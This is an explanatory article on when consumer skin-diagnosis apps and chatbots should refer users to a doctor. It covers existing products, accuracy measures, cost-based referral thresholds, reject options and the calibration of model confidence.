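# When consumer diagnostic AI should refer: poor photos, rare conditions and uncertain advice

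## What does a patient-facing system decide when it is shown a photo?

Consumer diagnostic AI is software that takes a photo or a description of symptoms from a member of the public and returns an opinion on what the problem might be, whether it needs a doctor, or both. Most of it runs on phones. The image-based kind deals mainly with skin and ranges from apps that only check moles to general chatbots that accept pictures. Often no clinician is involved, so the reply can determine whether a person books an appointment.

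Suppose a woman notices a dark mole on her calf, photographs it one evening under a lamp, and sends the picture in. It is blurred. The mole is plainly there, but its border and colours, which a dermatologist would want to inspect, have smeared together. The system has several possible responses:

- name a condition, or list several candidates
- give a risk rating, such as low or high
- hedge ("probably harmless, though it is hard to be sure")
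- ask for another photo
- decline to assess the mole
- refer her, with a stated urgency: today, within two weeks, at the next routine appointment

Some of these address what the mole is and others address what she should do about it, and a system can do either without the other. *Referral* means advising the user to see a clinician and saying how soon. *Abstention* means giving no diagnosis or risk rating, whether or not the system sends the user elsewhere. A system does both when it replies that the picture is too blurred to assess, but that a doctor should look at a new dark mole within two weeks. An error message with no advice is only abstention, and leaves her no better informed. The hedge is the least clear of the six, because it sounds prudent but gives her nothing to do.

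### What the products return

Skin-cancer risk apps rate a spot's risk without naming a condition. The best studied is SkinVision, which Dutch health insurers have paid for since 2019. A user photographs one spot and quickly gets a rating of "low" or "high". According to SkinVision's *What does a high risk assessment mean*, the rating is based on the image and any symptoms the user has reported, and "high" means that a professional should examine the spot in person. A high rating does not mean that the spot is cancer. Only about one in three people who get one end up needing treatment, according to SkinVision's *Why did I get different results*. The same page tells users who get both a low and a high rating for one spot to follow the high one.

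SkinVision sends some photos to people instead of software. Its *How to take and upload a photo* lists these cases: hair, tattoos or fluid over the spot, skin folds, ears, lips, crowded moles, light spots on light skin and dark spots on dark skin. For these, the company offers a "Standard Check", in which specialists look at the photo and reply within about 48 hours. Its subscription plans do not cover that check, so subscribers who need it wait longer and pay separately. SkinVision also does not support some phones because their cameras produce photos that its technology cannot process, according to its *Why can’t I take a photo?*

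Condition-matching tools do roughly the reverse. They name possible conditions and may leave the user to decide how to act. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google prototype that displays three to seven possible conditions, each with textbook images and notes on symptoms and treatment. The researchers left out advice on what to do next to avoid being prescriptive. In an experiment with 2,345 people who imagined that the pictured skin was their own, 23% of those with the tool named the condition correctly, against 8% of those using ordinary web search. The tool's users did not choose the right next step significantly more often than the web searchers.

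Commercial skin checkers tend to include advice on what to do next. According to myGP's *Check your skin concerns with an AI powered skin scanner*, its tool lists the five most likely conditions and advises users on whether to see a doctor. The software comes from Autoderm, which also supplies the free SmartSkin Checker offered by the British pharmacy chain Boots. The Boots tool gives one of three risk levels, which Autoderm's *More than one skin check every minute* (2026) links to self-care, a pharmacist or online doctor, or urgent referral. The two tools share a supplier but give users different kinds of answer. What a product returns is a design decision that the accuracy of the underlying model does not settle.

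A general chatbot is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It has no fixed output, so the format does not determine which of the six responses the woman with the mole will get. OpenAI opened a health feature of ChatGPT to US users in July 2026. Its announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), says recent models have improved at asking for missing context, explaining uncertainty and recognising when someone may need care. The announcement covers medical records, lab results and wearables but does not discuss photos. ChatGPT does accept photos, however, and researchers have begun to evaluate it as a skin app. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT and three dedicated apps on the same 102 skin images. In one case from *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs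 for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026), two leading chatbots mistook an early melanoma on an ear for a harmless warty growth and advised that the patient could be discharged.

Finally, patients meet some regulated systems in a pharmacy or a surgery. Skin Analytics (2026), a British company, launched DERM Zero in June 2026 for use on a standard smartphone, with certification in the EU's highest class of medical device. It flags suspect lesions for medical assessment and marks the others "no further action needed" (O'Shea, 2026, *DERM Zero enables clinical grade skin check on smartphone*). No clinician reviews the result. The second output is the boldest of any product here because it closes the case. SkinVision, by comparison, tells users to consult a doctor if a spot changes shape or colour, itches or bleeds. Clinicians call this *safety-netting*, which means telling people which changes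 should bring them back, and when, even if they don't need a visit now.

Skin Analytics says the parent system, DERM, is in use at 24 NHS hospitals and has assessed more than 230,000 patients. In October 2026, the company announced a rollout across the NHS's South East region. But DERM's record comes from hospital pathways that use a dermoscope, the lighted magnifying lens dermatologists use to examine moles. Its results there may not hold for photos taken with a phone camera alone.

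### How many people use them

Chatbots are by far the most widely used of these systems. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reports that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. KFF (2026), an American health-policy organisation, polled adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. The poll also found that 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is the referral question. Thirteen percent had uploaded personal medical information, but KFF's examples were test results and doctors' notes, so this figure does not measure how many people upload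 photos of moles.

Many of these users cannot see a doctor as easily as they can use a chatbot. About one in five people who had used AI for health told KFF that a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider, and a similar share said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In a March 2026 British survey analysed by researchers at King's College London, 15% of people had consulted a chatbot instead of arranging to see their GP. Nearly a quarter of that group blamed long NHS waits, and a fifth said the chatbot had not prompted them to seek professional help, as Pharmacy Business reports. Advice to see a doctor is less useful to someone who has already failed to get an appointment, and the system probably needs to tell them more about how soon to be seen and where.

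Dedicated skin apps reach fewer people, though SkinVision still reports over three million users and six million checks. Autoderm reports more than one check a minute through the Boots service, which would be over half a million a year. When a Dutch insurer gave 2.2 million adults free access to SkinVision in 2019, only about 1% used it, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) found 18,960 users with at least one successful assessment to study.

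The fullest survey of available dermatology apps comes from a task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV), which searched the Apple and Google stores across 44 countries in January 2024 and identified 420 apps. Of these, 60% were for laypeople and 12% used AI, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026). Only 33 apps were for self-diagnosis, and most of those used AI, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026).

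The task force repeated the search in May 2026 for AI skin-cancer tools only. It counted 38, of which 17 were new, and found peer-reviewed evidence for only one of the new ones. Only 32% of the 38 disclosed how far they had been clinically validated, and 8% described any monitoring after clearance. These figures measure disclosure, since most developers did not answer the reviewers' requests and the reviewers relied largely on store descriptions and websites. Some apps may have better evidence than their developers advertise, but a person choosing a mole checker from an app store today has little evidence to judge it by.

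### Why most of the evidence concerns skin

People can photograph their skin with a phone, and skin problems are hard to describe in words. As Sayres and Liu point out, someone who sees red dots on their legs will not think to search for "palpable purpura". A photo spares them from having to find the right words. Skin is also convenient for researchers, because a biopsy gives a firm answer about whether a lesion was cancer, and dermatologists have assembled public collections of biopsy-proven images on which anyone can test a model.

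People also photograph teeth, eyes and wounds. A dentist interviewed by Tanatarova (2026) in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* describes patients who arrive worried about extensive dental work because a chatbot mistook a stain for a cavity. This anecdote doesn't show how often chatbots alarm people unnecessarily. Applying lessons from moles to these other photos is extrapolation, because the diseases, the harm from delay and the difficulty of taking a usable picture all differ.

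### Counting good and bad advice

The usual measures of accuracy can all be calculated from one small table. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people photograph a mole, 20 of them have skin cancer, and the app either advises a visit or does not.

| | Visit advised | No visit advised | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No skin cancer | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

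*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the app flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 784 of 980, or 80%. *Prevalence* is how common the disease is among the people tested, here 2%.

How often a flag is right depends on how common cancer is among the people tested, so the figure means little unless one knows which group it came from. Of the 214 people whom this app sends to a doctor, 18 have cancer, about one in twelve. If the same app, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is run on a test set in which half the lesions are malignant, 82% of the flagged cases are cancer. Such test sets are common. Shah and Agarwal used 51 malignant and 51 benign images, and half of the 200 lesions in the test by Lynch were cancerous or precancerous. Cancer is much rarer among real users. In a Dutch trial of SkinVision that MDedge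 reports, between 2% and 3% of participants received a skin-cancer diagnosis over a year. DERM's hospital figures work out at roughly nine cancers per hundred patients, even though those patients were already in a skin-cancer pathway.

*Under-triage* is advising less urgent care than a case needs, and *over-triage* is advising more. The two people with cancer whom the app told to stay at home received *false reassurance*, the worst form of under-triage. Most of the 196 are over-triaged, but a few may have some other condition that merits a visit. The table also doesn't show errors of timing. If one of the 18 has a fast-growing melanoma and the app advised mentioning it at the next routine appointment, the app under-triaged the case even though it flagged it.

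*Calibration* applies to probabilities, not yes-or-no advice. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% chance of cancer turn out to be cancer. To be useful, its probabilities must also distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk. If 20 of 1,000 people had cancer, an app that gave everyone a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from it who should see a doctor.

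Declining to answer some cases can also raise an app's measured sensitivity. Suppose both missed cancers were among 100 blurred photos, and the makers reprogram the app to decline blurred photos. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, falls to 90%, and its sensitivity on those cases rises to 100%. The two people whose cancers were missed are no better off unless the app also tells them where to go next. Readers of a published accuracy figure should ask what happened to the cases that the researchers or the software left out.

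### Three reasons to be unsure

An app could be uncertain about the blurred mole for any of three reasons: the photo may lack the necessary information, the model's training data may include few or no examples of the condition, or the photo may fit several conditions, so that even experts would disagree. A single confidence score, such as 55%, doesn't distinguish between these causes. Machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds: *epistemic*, which more training data would reduce, and *aleatoric*, which remains because the input doesn't determine the answer. This division groups a blurred photo with a truly ambiguous mole, but the difference matters to the patient because she can retake a blurred photo in ten seconds.

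When a photo is poor, asking for another is usually the easiest response, since a new one may show what the first missed, such as the border of a mole. But a retake won't help if the spot is on a tattoo or in the fold of an ear, which is why SkinVision passes such spots to human reviewers. Other relevant facts aren't in the photo at all, such as whether the mole has changed in recent months or started to bleed, so the system has to ask the patient about them.

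If the system doesn't cover a condition, a sharper photo may well produce the same mistake. Autoderm's software screens for about 70 skin conditions, and Autoderm cites a study in which the software's top five suggestions included the right diagnosis 89% of the time for "in-scope conditions". A classifier with a fixed list of conditions divides all its probability among them whatever the photo shows, so it labels an unlisted disease as a listed one, sometimes with high confidence. A dermatologist might recognise the disease at a glance, so the system should abstain and refer the case to a person. Choosing the urgency of the referral is harder because the system has no good estimate of how serious the condition is. Symptoms such as pain, fever or rapid growth may be a better guide than the photo.

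Some lesions are difficult even for experts to classify. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* summarises a 2026 comparison of 652 physicians with three AI models on 1,117 cases. The most accurate group, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience, chose correctly among nine categories 74.2% of the time, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Some of their wrong answers must have been plain error. But they had dermoscopic images as well as ordinary photographs, far more than a phone user can supply, and some of the cases they got wrong were probably ambiguous on any image.

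A biopsy would help here, and a few weeks of watching might, but retaking the photo or getting a second opinion on it would not help much. The system's advice in the meantime should depend on which conditions are possible. If a rash could be either of two mild conditions that people treat at home in much the same way, the system can say that it cannot tell them apart, suggest self-care and explain when to seek medical help. If a mole could be either a harmless growth or a melanoma, the system should not base its advice only on the likelier diagnosis, and the patient may need an appointment even though the mole is probably harmless. Whether the chance of melanoma is low enough for the patient to reasonably stay at home depends on how much harm a missed cancer would do compared with an unnecessary visit, which cannot be determined from a photo.

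## How likely must serious disease be before the system should refer?

Pauker and Kassirer published a way to make this comparison in 1975. They asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, given that treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one both do harm. This probability is called the threshold. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that the same reasoning covers other decisions, such as whether to send a patient to a higher level of care. For consumer AI, the *referral threshold* is the probability of serious disease above which the system advises a visit.

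Doctors often reason this way without numbers. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. An appointment to look at a mole does far less harm than chemotherapy, so the threshold for referral should be low.

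### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the woman's mole is cancer. If the system refers her and the mole is harmless, she makes an unneeded visit, which costs C_visit. The chance of that is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of referring her is (1 − *p*) × C_visit. If the system tells her to stay at home and the mole is cancer, the cost is C_miss, so the expected cost of not referring her is *p* × C_miss. Referral is the better choice when

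*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_visit

which rearranges to

*p* > C_visit / (C_visit + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed disease is relative to an unneeded visit. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A ratio of 10 gives 9%, and a ratio of 500 gives 0.2%. This comparison covers more than money. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) includes medical harm, psychological and social burdens, and lost opportunities.

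C_miss counts only the harm added by delay. It is the harm of not referring a patient with cancer, minus the harm that patient would suffer even with a prompt referral. A melanoma may spread during a six-month delay, whereas a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that grows slowly and seldom spreads, usually just becomes harder to remove. The threshold for referring suspected melanoma should therefore be lower. Safety-netting reduces C_miss for both cancers if it brings people back sooner.

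Nobody knows exactly how bad each mistake is, and Nixon and colleagues think this is the main reason few clinicians use the formula. They suggest starting from the probability, *p*, and acting if under-acting is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as over-acting. In one of their cases, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing them is about 6%. Antibiotics would make sense only if leaving her untreated were at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. The researchers judged that it was not and preferred to watch and wait. For a mole with a 5% chance of being cancer, missing the cancer would have to be at least 19 times as bad as referring needlessly. Many people would consider a missed melanoma much more than 19 times as bad as a wasted appointment, so they can decide to refer without settling whether the true ratio is 50 or 500.

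### Why confidence in the top diagnosis is the wrong trigger

That same mole is 95% likely to be benign, so of every 100 people with such a mole, five have cancer. With a threshold of 2%, all 100 should see a doctor. An app programmed to reassure users whenever it is at least 95% confident that a spot is harmless would reassure all of them, even though that rule sounds strict.

An app can also make the opposite mistake, referring someone unnecessarily because it can't tell which of two mild conditions is causing a rash. The decision to refer should depend on the combined probability of all the conditions that need a prompt visit. If an app gives a spot a 1.5% chance of being melanoma and a 1.5% chance of being squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, the combined chance is 3%, which is above a 2% threshold even though neither cancer reaches it alone.

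A test of diagnostic accuracy can be a poor test of referral. Lynch asked two chatbots separately for a diagnosis, a confidence level and whether the patient could safely go without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, called a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence. Both cancers need a doctor, so the main danger of this error was that the patient would be seen too late. Both chatbots made a much worse error when they mistook an ear melanoma for a harmless growth, because this changed the advice from referral to discharge.

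The same calculation can determine how urgent a referral should be. Suppose that waiting six extra weeks with a melanoma is ten times as bad as taking an urgent appointment unnecessarily. The threshold for an urgent appointment is then 1/11, or about 9%. A person with a 5% chance of melanoma should see a doctor, but can take an ordinary appointment.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

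Suppose 10,000 people check a spot with an app that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, as in the earlier example, but only 1% of the spots are malignant. The app flags 90 of the 100 cancers and 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless spots, so one in 23 of its 2,070 referrals is cancer. The app reassures the other 7,930 people, and 10 of them have cancer, or one in 793.

With a threshold of 2%, the app gives both groups the right advice, since the chance of cancer is 4.3% among those it flags and 0.13% among the rest. This depends on the prevalence. A flag from this app multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a clear result divides them by eight. Where someone ends up depends on where they started:

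| Share of checked spots that are malignant | Chance of cancer if flagged | Chance of cancer if not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 53% | 3.0% |

At a prevalence of 0.2%, even people the app flags are below the 2% threshold, while at 20%, even people it clears are above it. A developer who tunes a yes-or-no app on patients at a specialist clinic can't assume its advice will suit the general public. Age and a family history of melanoma also change a person's starting odds, so the system should ask about them.

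The table optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in each group. A 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the triage of suspicious skin lesions*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found very little evidence from primary care or other settings where skin cancer is uncommon. Most of the data came from specialist centres in the United States and Western Europe, and from people with pale skin, so accuracy in the general population may be lower.

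### Missed cancers against false alarms

A developer can usually make an app flag more or fewer spots by moving its cut-off. Flagging more catches more cancers but sends more healthy people to the doctor. The 2026 *JAMA Dermatology* study mentioned earlier, led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas, suggests that doctors and models can make this trade-off quite differently. The most experienced dermatologists were best at naming the condition. The strongest of the three AI systems was a version of PanDerm, a large dermatology model, that used only dermoscopic images. It named 72.2% of cases correctly, compared with 65.9% for the average physician.

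In the simpler task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones, PanDerm correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions as benign and the physicians identified 65%, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. A second version, which also used ordinary photographs and patient details, identified 97%. The most experienced dermatologists caught the largest share of cancers. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes the physicians as more cautious, accepting false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

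That description fits the experts better than the average physician. The study also reports balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 for the image-only model and 0.65 for the physicians. These figures imply that the model caught about 70% of the cancers and the physicians about 65%. If so, the average physician raised many more false alarms than the model and still missed slightly more cancers.

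Whether the model's balance of sensitivity and specificity would suit the public depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unneeded visit. Among the 10,000 people in the example, a system with 70% sensitivity and 94% specificity would send 594 healthy people to a doctor and miss 30 cancers. The earlier app would send 1,980 and miss 10. The first system therefore avoids about 69 unneeded visits for each extra cancer it misses, so it is the better choice only if a missed cancer is less than about 69 times as bad as an unneeded visit.

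PanDerm's results come from dermoscopic images and a deliberately difficult set of cases, so a phone app might do better or worse. Its 94% specificity also depends on the cut-off, which a developer could lower to catch more cancers, though this might not catch all of those it missed. Many of the missed cancers were on the hands and feet, and the researchers suspect that public training sets contain too few melanomas from those areas. With the extra information, the second version's accuracy at naming conditions fell to 66.3%. Dermatology Times says the researchers partly attribute this fall to a difference between the training and test photographs.

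### Who decides how bad a missed cancer is?

In practice, the developer chooses the threshold. Referring everyone whose chance of cancer is above 5% implicitly treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unneeded visit. The company doesn't pay for unneeded visits, but a missed melanoma could bring a lawsuit or bad publicity, so it probably has an interest in a low threshold. An insurer that pays for the visits has reason to want a higher one.

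The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 British patients, members of the public and GPs chose between imaginary AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and more to GPs than to the others. This supports a low threshold for referral but doesn't show how low it should be. People interviewed for the Cambridge thesis also worried most about missed cancers, but they feared that many false alarms would add to the work of strained health services.

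Unneeded visits can lead to further harm. A worried doctor may remove a harmless mole, leaving a scar. Screening can also find cancers that would never have troubled the patient. Dennison, Wright and colleagues count such overdiagnosis as a harm, alongside false positives and false negatives, in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*. The simple formula leaves out the harm of finding these cancers.

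When there is a waiting list, an unneeded visit can also delay other patients, including some with cancer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass some questions to a limited number of experts, and sets the penalty for doing so according to how busy the experts are. By the same reasoning, an app should raise its threshold for referral when clinics are full. It seems better, however, to keep the threshold for a visit steady and reserve urgent appointments for those at higher risk, because the app seldom knows how long the local queue is and few people would want advice about the same mole to change from month to month.

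Hospitals hope AI will shorten the queue by finding harmless lesions. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) assessed such tools as a way to reduce specialist appointments. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) examined 24 NHS trusts that had introduced one system. It found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis after referral for suspected cancer, as some trusts improved and others got worse.

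Adjusting the referral threshold for the price of a visit can be unfair. In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening*, Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between screenings priced from nothing to €40, but an uninsured person may have to pay far more for a visit. Suppose two women have the same mole, with a 5% chance of cancer, but a visit is five times as burdensome for the first woman. Her cost ratio is 10 instead of 50, which makes her threshold 9% instead of 2%. An app that followed the formula would tell her to stay at home and send the other woman to a doctor. It would be fairer to tell both women the risk and how soon they should be seen, mention any cheaper service, and let them decide what they can afford.

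### Chow's rule and the option of declining

So far we have assumed that the system must either refer or reassure. In 1970 Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. In the simplest version, a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty, *c*. The classifier should decline when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *c* = 0.2 as an example. For a mole, that means answering "cancer" when the probability of cancer is above 80%, answering "benign" when it is below 20% and declining in between.

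In this form, the rule would be dangerous for moles. It treats both errors as equally bad, so it would call a mole with a 15% chance of cancer benign. Suppose instead that an unneeded visit carries a penalty of 1, a missed cancer carries a penalty of 50, and having a dermatologist settle a declined case from the photos carries a penalty of 0.5. Reassuring the user then has the lowest expected penalty when the chance of cancer is below 1%, and referring them has the lowest when it is above 50%. Between those thresholds, the system should decline to decide and pass the case to the dermatologist. However, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are.

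Declining a case can carry a low, fixed penalty only if someone else takes it. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a caller to a customer representative. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, suggest passing the case to a human expert. It is reasonable to assume that someone will take the case in a hospital. DERM now discharges harmless lesions without a dermatologist at 18 NHS trusts in South East England, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*. Its patients are already in the hospital's care, so clinicians can see those it doesn't discharge.

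Later researchers included this second decision-maker in the mathematics. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) distinguishes *learning to reject*, in which a model learns when to decline without information about who takes over, from *learning to defer*, in which training accounts for the expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes deferring in clinical use as "a routing or escalation decision".

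When an app used at home declines to give an answer, the user has to decide whether to see a doctor. Suppose the app tells people whose moles have a 5% chance of cancer, "I cannot tell," and 40% of them see a doctor. With the same costs as before, the expected cost per person is 0.95 for referral and 2.5 for reassurance. For declining, it is 40% of the first figure plus 60% of the second, which is 1.88, or about twice the figure for referral. Whatever share of people see a doctor, the expected cost of declining is a weighted average of the other two, so it can't be less than the lower one.

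This argument rests on arithmetic, and the 40% is invented. But someone who hopes that a mole is harmless could easily find "I cannot tell" reassuring, because they assume the app would have said so if the mole looked like cancer.

The argument assumes that people with cancer are no more likely than others to see a doctor after the app declines. They might be more likely to go, because users know whether a mole has bled. If most people with bleeding moles saw a doctor and most others didn't, declining could work better than referring everyone. But the app could ask about bleeding and advise each person accordingly.

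### Should the app tell everyone to see a doctor?

Advice to "see a doctor" carries no information if a cautious developer adds it to every answer to avoid choosing a threshold. After reading it, a user has no more or less reason to suspect cancer than before, and if she was unsure whether to go, she still is.

Some algorithms come close to this without anyone intending it. *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence* describes a simulation in which algorithms marked 92.7% of skin lesions as suspicious. Their sensitivity was 99.7%, but their specificity was only 8.2%. A suspicious result would raise a 1% chance of cancer to only about 1.1%. An all-clear would lower that 1% to about 0.04%, but few people would get one.

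People who favour blanket caution can reply that the advice is meant to keep users safe, whether or not it informs them. A doctor can examine the rest of the skin, feel the lesion and arrange a biopsy. A visit may take an afternoon, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. These critics can also point out that the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and that few apps have shown that their estimates are accurate for the general public.

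In the example of 10,000 people, referring everyone would catch the 10 cancers that the app misses but add 7,920 unneeded visits, or 792 for each extra cancer caught. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded visit should therefore prefer to refer everyone.

But this assumes that everyone who is told to see a doctor goes. If 80% of the people flagged by the app went, 72 of the 100 people with cancer would see a doctor. Telling every user to go would do better only if more than 72% of them went, and people who get the same advice for every spot may start to ignore it. The extra visits would also take up appointments that people with cancer need.

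The case for sending every user to a doctor is strongest when an app can't tell higher-risk moles from lower-risk ones. If the app can reliably separate moles with a 5% chance of cancer from those with a 0.1% chance, giving everyone the same advice would waste that useful information.

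## Can a model's confidence show which cases to refer?

An image classifier assigns a probability to every condition on its list. Whether an app can rely on these probabilities to apply the referral threshold depends on how the classifier produces them.

### From a photo to a percentage

An image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns the pixels of a photo into one score for each condition. These scores, called *logits*, can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, the *softmax*, converts them into probabilities:

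probability of condition *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)]

where *z*ᵢ is the logit for condition *i*. Suppose a network with three conditions on its list gives the woman's mole a logit of 6 for a harmless mole, 1.5 for melanoma and 0 for a benign warty growth. The softmax turns these into 98.7%, 1.1% and 0.2%. The results always add up to 100%, but nothing in the formula ensures that 1.1% of such moles are melanomas.

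Training tends to make these figures too extreme. Developers show the network photos with known diagnoses and adjust it to reduce a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right diagnosis. The penalty is 0.105 when that probability is 90%, and 0.010 when it is 99%. Even after the network classifies every training photo correctly, pushing these probabilities closer to 100% lowers the penalty further. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this to explain why large networks are often overconfident about new images.

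They measured the problem with *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, they sorted predictions into bins by confidence, found the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. One large network, tested on everyday pictures in 100 categories, had an expected calibration error of 16.5%.

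Dividing every logit by a single number, the *temperature*, before the softmax reduced that error to 1.3%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images kept out of training. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For the woman's mole, a temperature of 1.5 gives probabilities of 93.6% for a harmless mole, 4.7% for melanoma and 1.7% for the warty growth. The top diagnosis is unchanged, but the melanoma probability has risen from 1.1% to 4.7%, so an app with a 2% referral threshold would now send her to a doctor.

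A single temperature can't correct both errors in a network that is overconfident about moles and underconfident about rashes. The method also relies on users' photos resembling the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration worsened on altered images even after temperature scaling.

A low calibration error is weak evidence that an app will refer the right people. If a network assigns a 1% probability of melanoma to a group of moles, and 4% of them are melanomas, its error is only three percentage points. But an app that refers patients at a 2% threshold would refer none of that group. The usual calculation of calibration error also checks only the probability of the top diagnosis, so it ignores the melanoma probability when melanoma ranks second.

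### Answering only the confident cases

A badly calibrated network may still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Selective prediction* relies on this. The developer ranks cases by a confidence score, often the probability of the top diagnosis, and lets the model answer only those above a cut-off.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 photos and gets 100 wrong. It then abstains on the 200 photos with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the errors. That leaves 40 errors in 800 answers, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5% at 80% coverage. Abstaining on 200 photos at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10%.

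Plotting the error rate at every cut-off gives an *error-coverage curve*, which most researchers call a risk-coverage curve. A smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this curve because the penalty for declining in Chow's rule is often hard to set. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. One fixes the highest acceptable error rate and answers as many cases as possible. The other fixes the coverage and minimises the error rate.

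A developer can sometimes set a maximum error rate and get a statistical guarantee that the model will stay within it on the cases it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) did this for a large collection of everyday photographs in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier answered almost 60% of the images, with a 99.9% probability that its top five labels would omit the right one in no more than 2% of the images it answered.

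Such a guarantee counts every error equally. Suppose four of the 40 remaining errors in the example are melanomas that the model classified as harmless with high confidence. If a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unneeded visit, and each other error is about as bad as one unneeded visit, the original 100 errors add up to 296 units of harm and the remaining 40 to 236. Halving the error rate has therefore reduced the harm by only about a fifth, before counting any burden from the 200 abstentions.

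A model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is lowest when the probability is near 50%, but the threshold for referral may be much lower. *SweetDeep* (2025) describes a wearable device for diabetes screening that returns "Don't Know" when the probability of diabetes is between 42% and 58%. If moles are referred when the probability of cancer is at least 2%, the hard decisions are the ones near 2%. The model is about 98% confident that those moles are harmless, so a filter based on confidence would not flag them as uncertain.

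### Ensembles and entropy

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the whole list of conditions:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

It is zero when one condition gets 100% and highest when all conditions are equally likely. With seven conditions, the maximum is 1.95.

Developers often calculate entropy from the averaged probabilities of an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks. The method assumes that the networks' predictions will be similar for familiar cases and differ for unfamiliar ones. *Monte Carlo dropout* approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network many times, switching off a different random part of it each time.

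If every network in an ensemble gives a mole a 50% chance of being melanoma, the photo is probably ambiguous. If half the networks give 0% and half give 100%, the average is still 50% and has the same entropy, but the uncertainty may come from a gap in the training data. Researchers distinguish these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions from the entropy of their combined prediction. The difference measures how much the networks disagree, and researchers treat it as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

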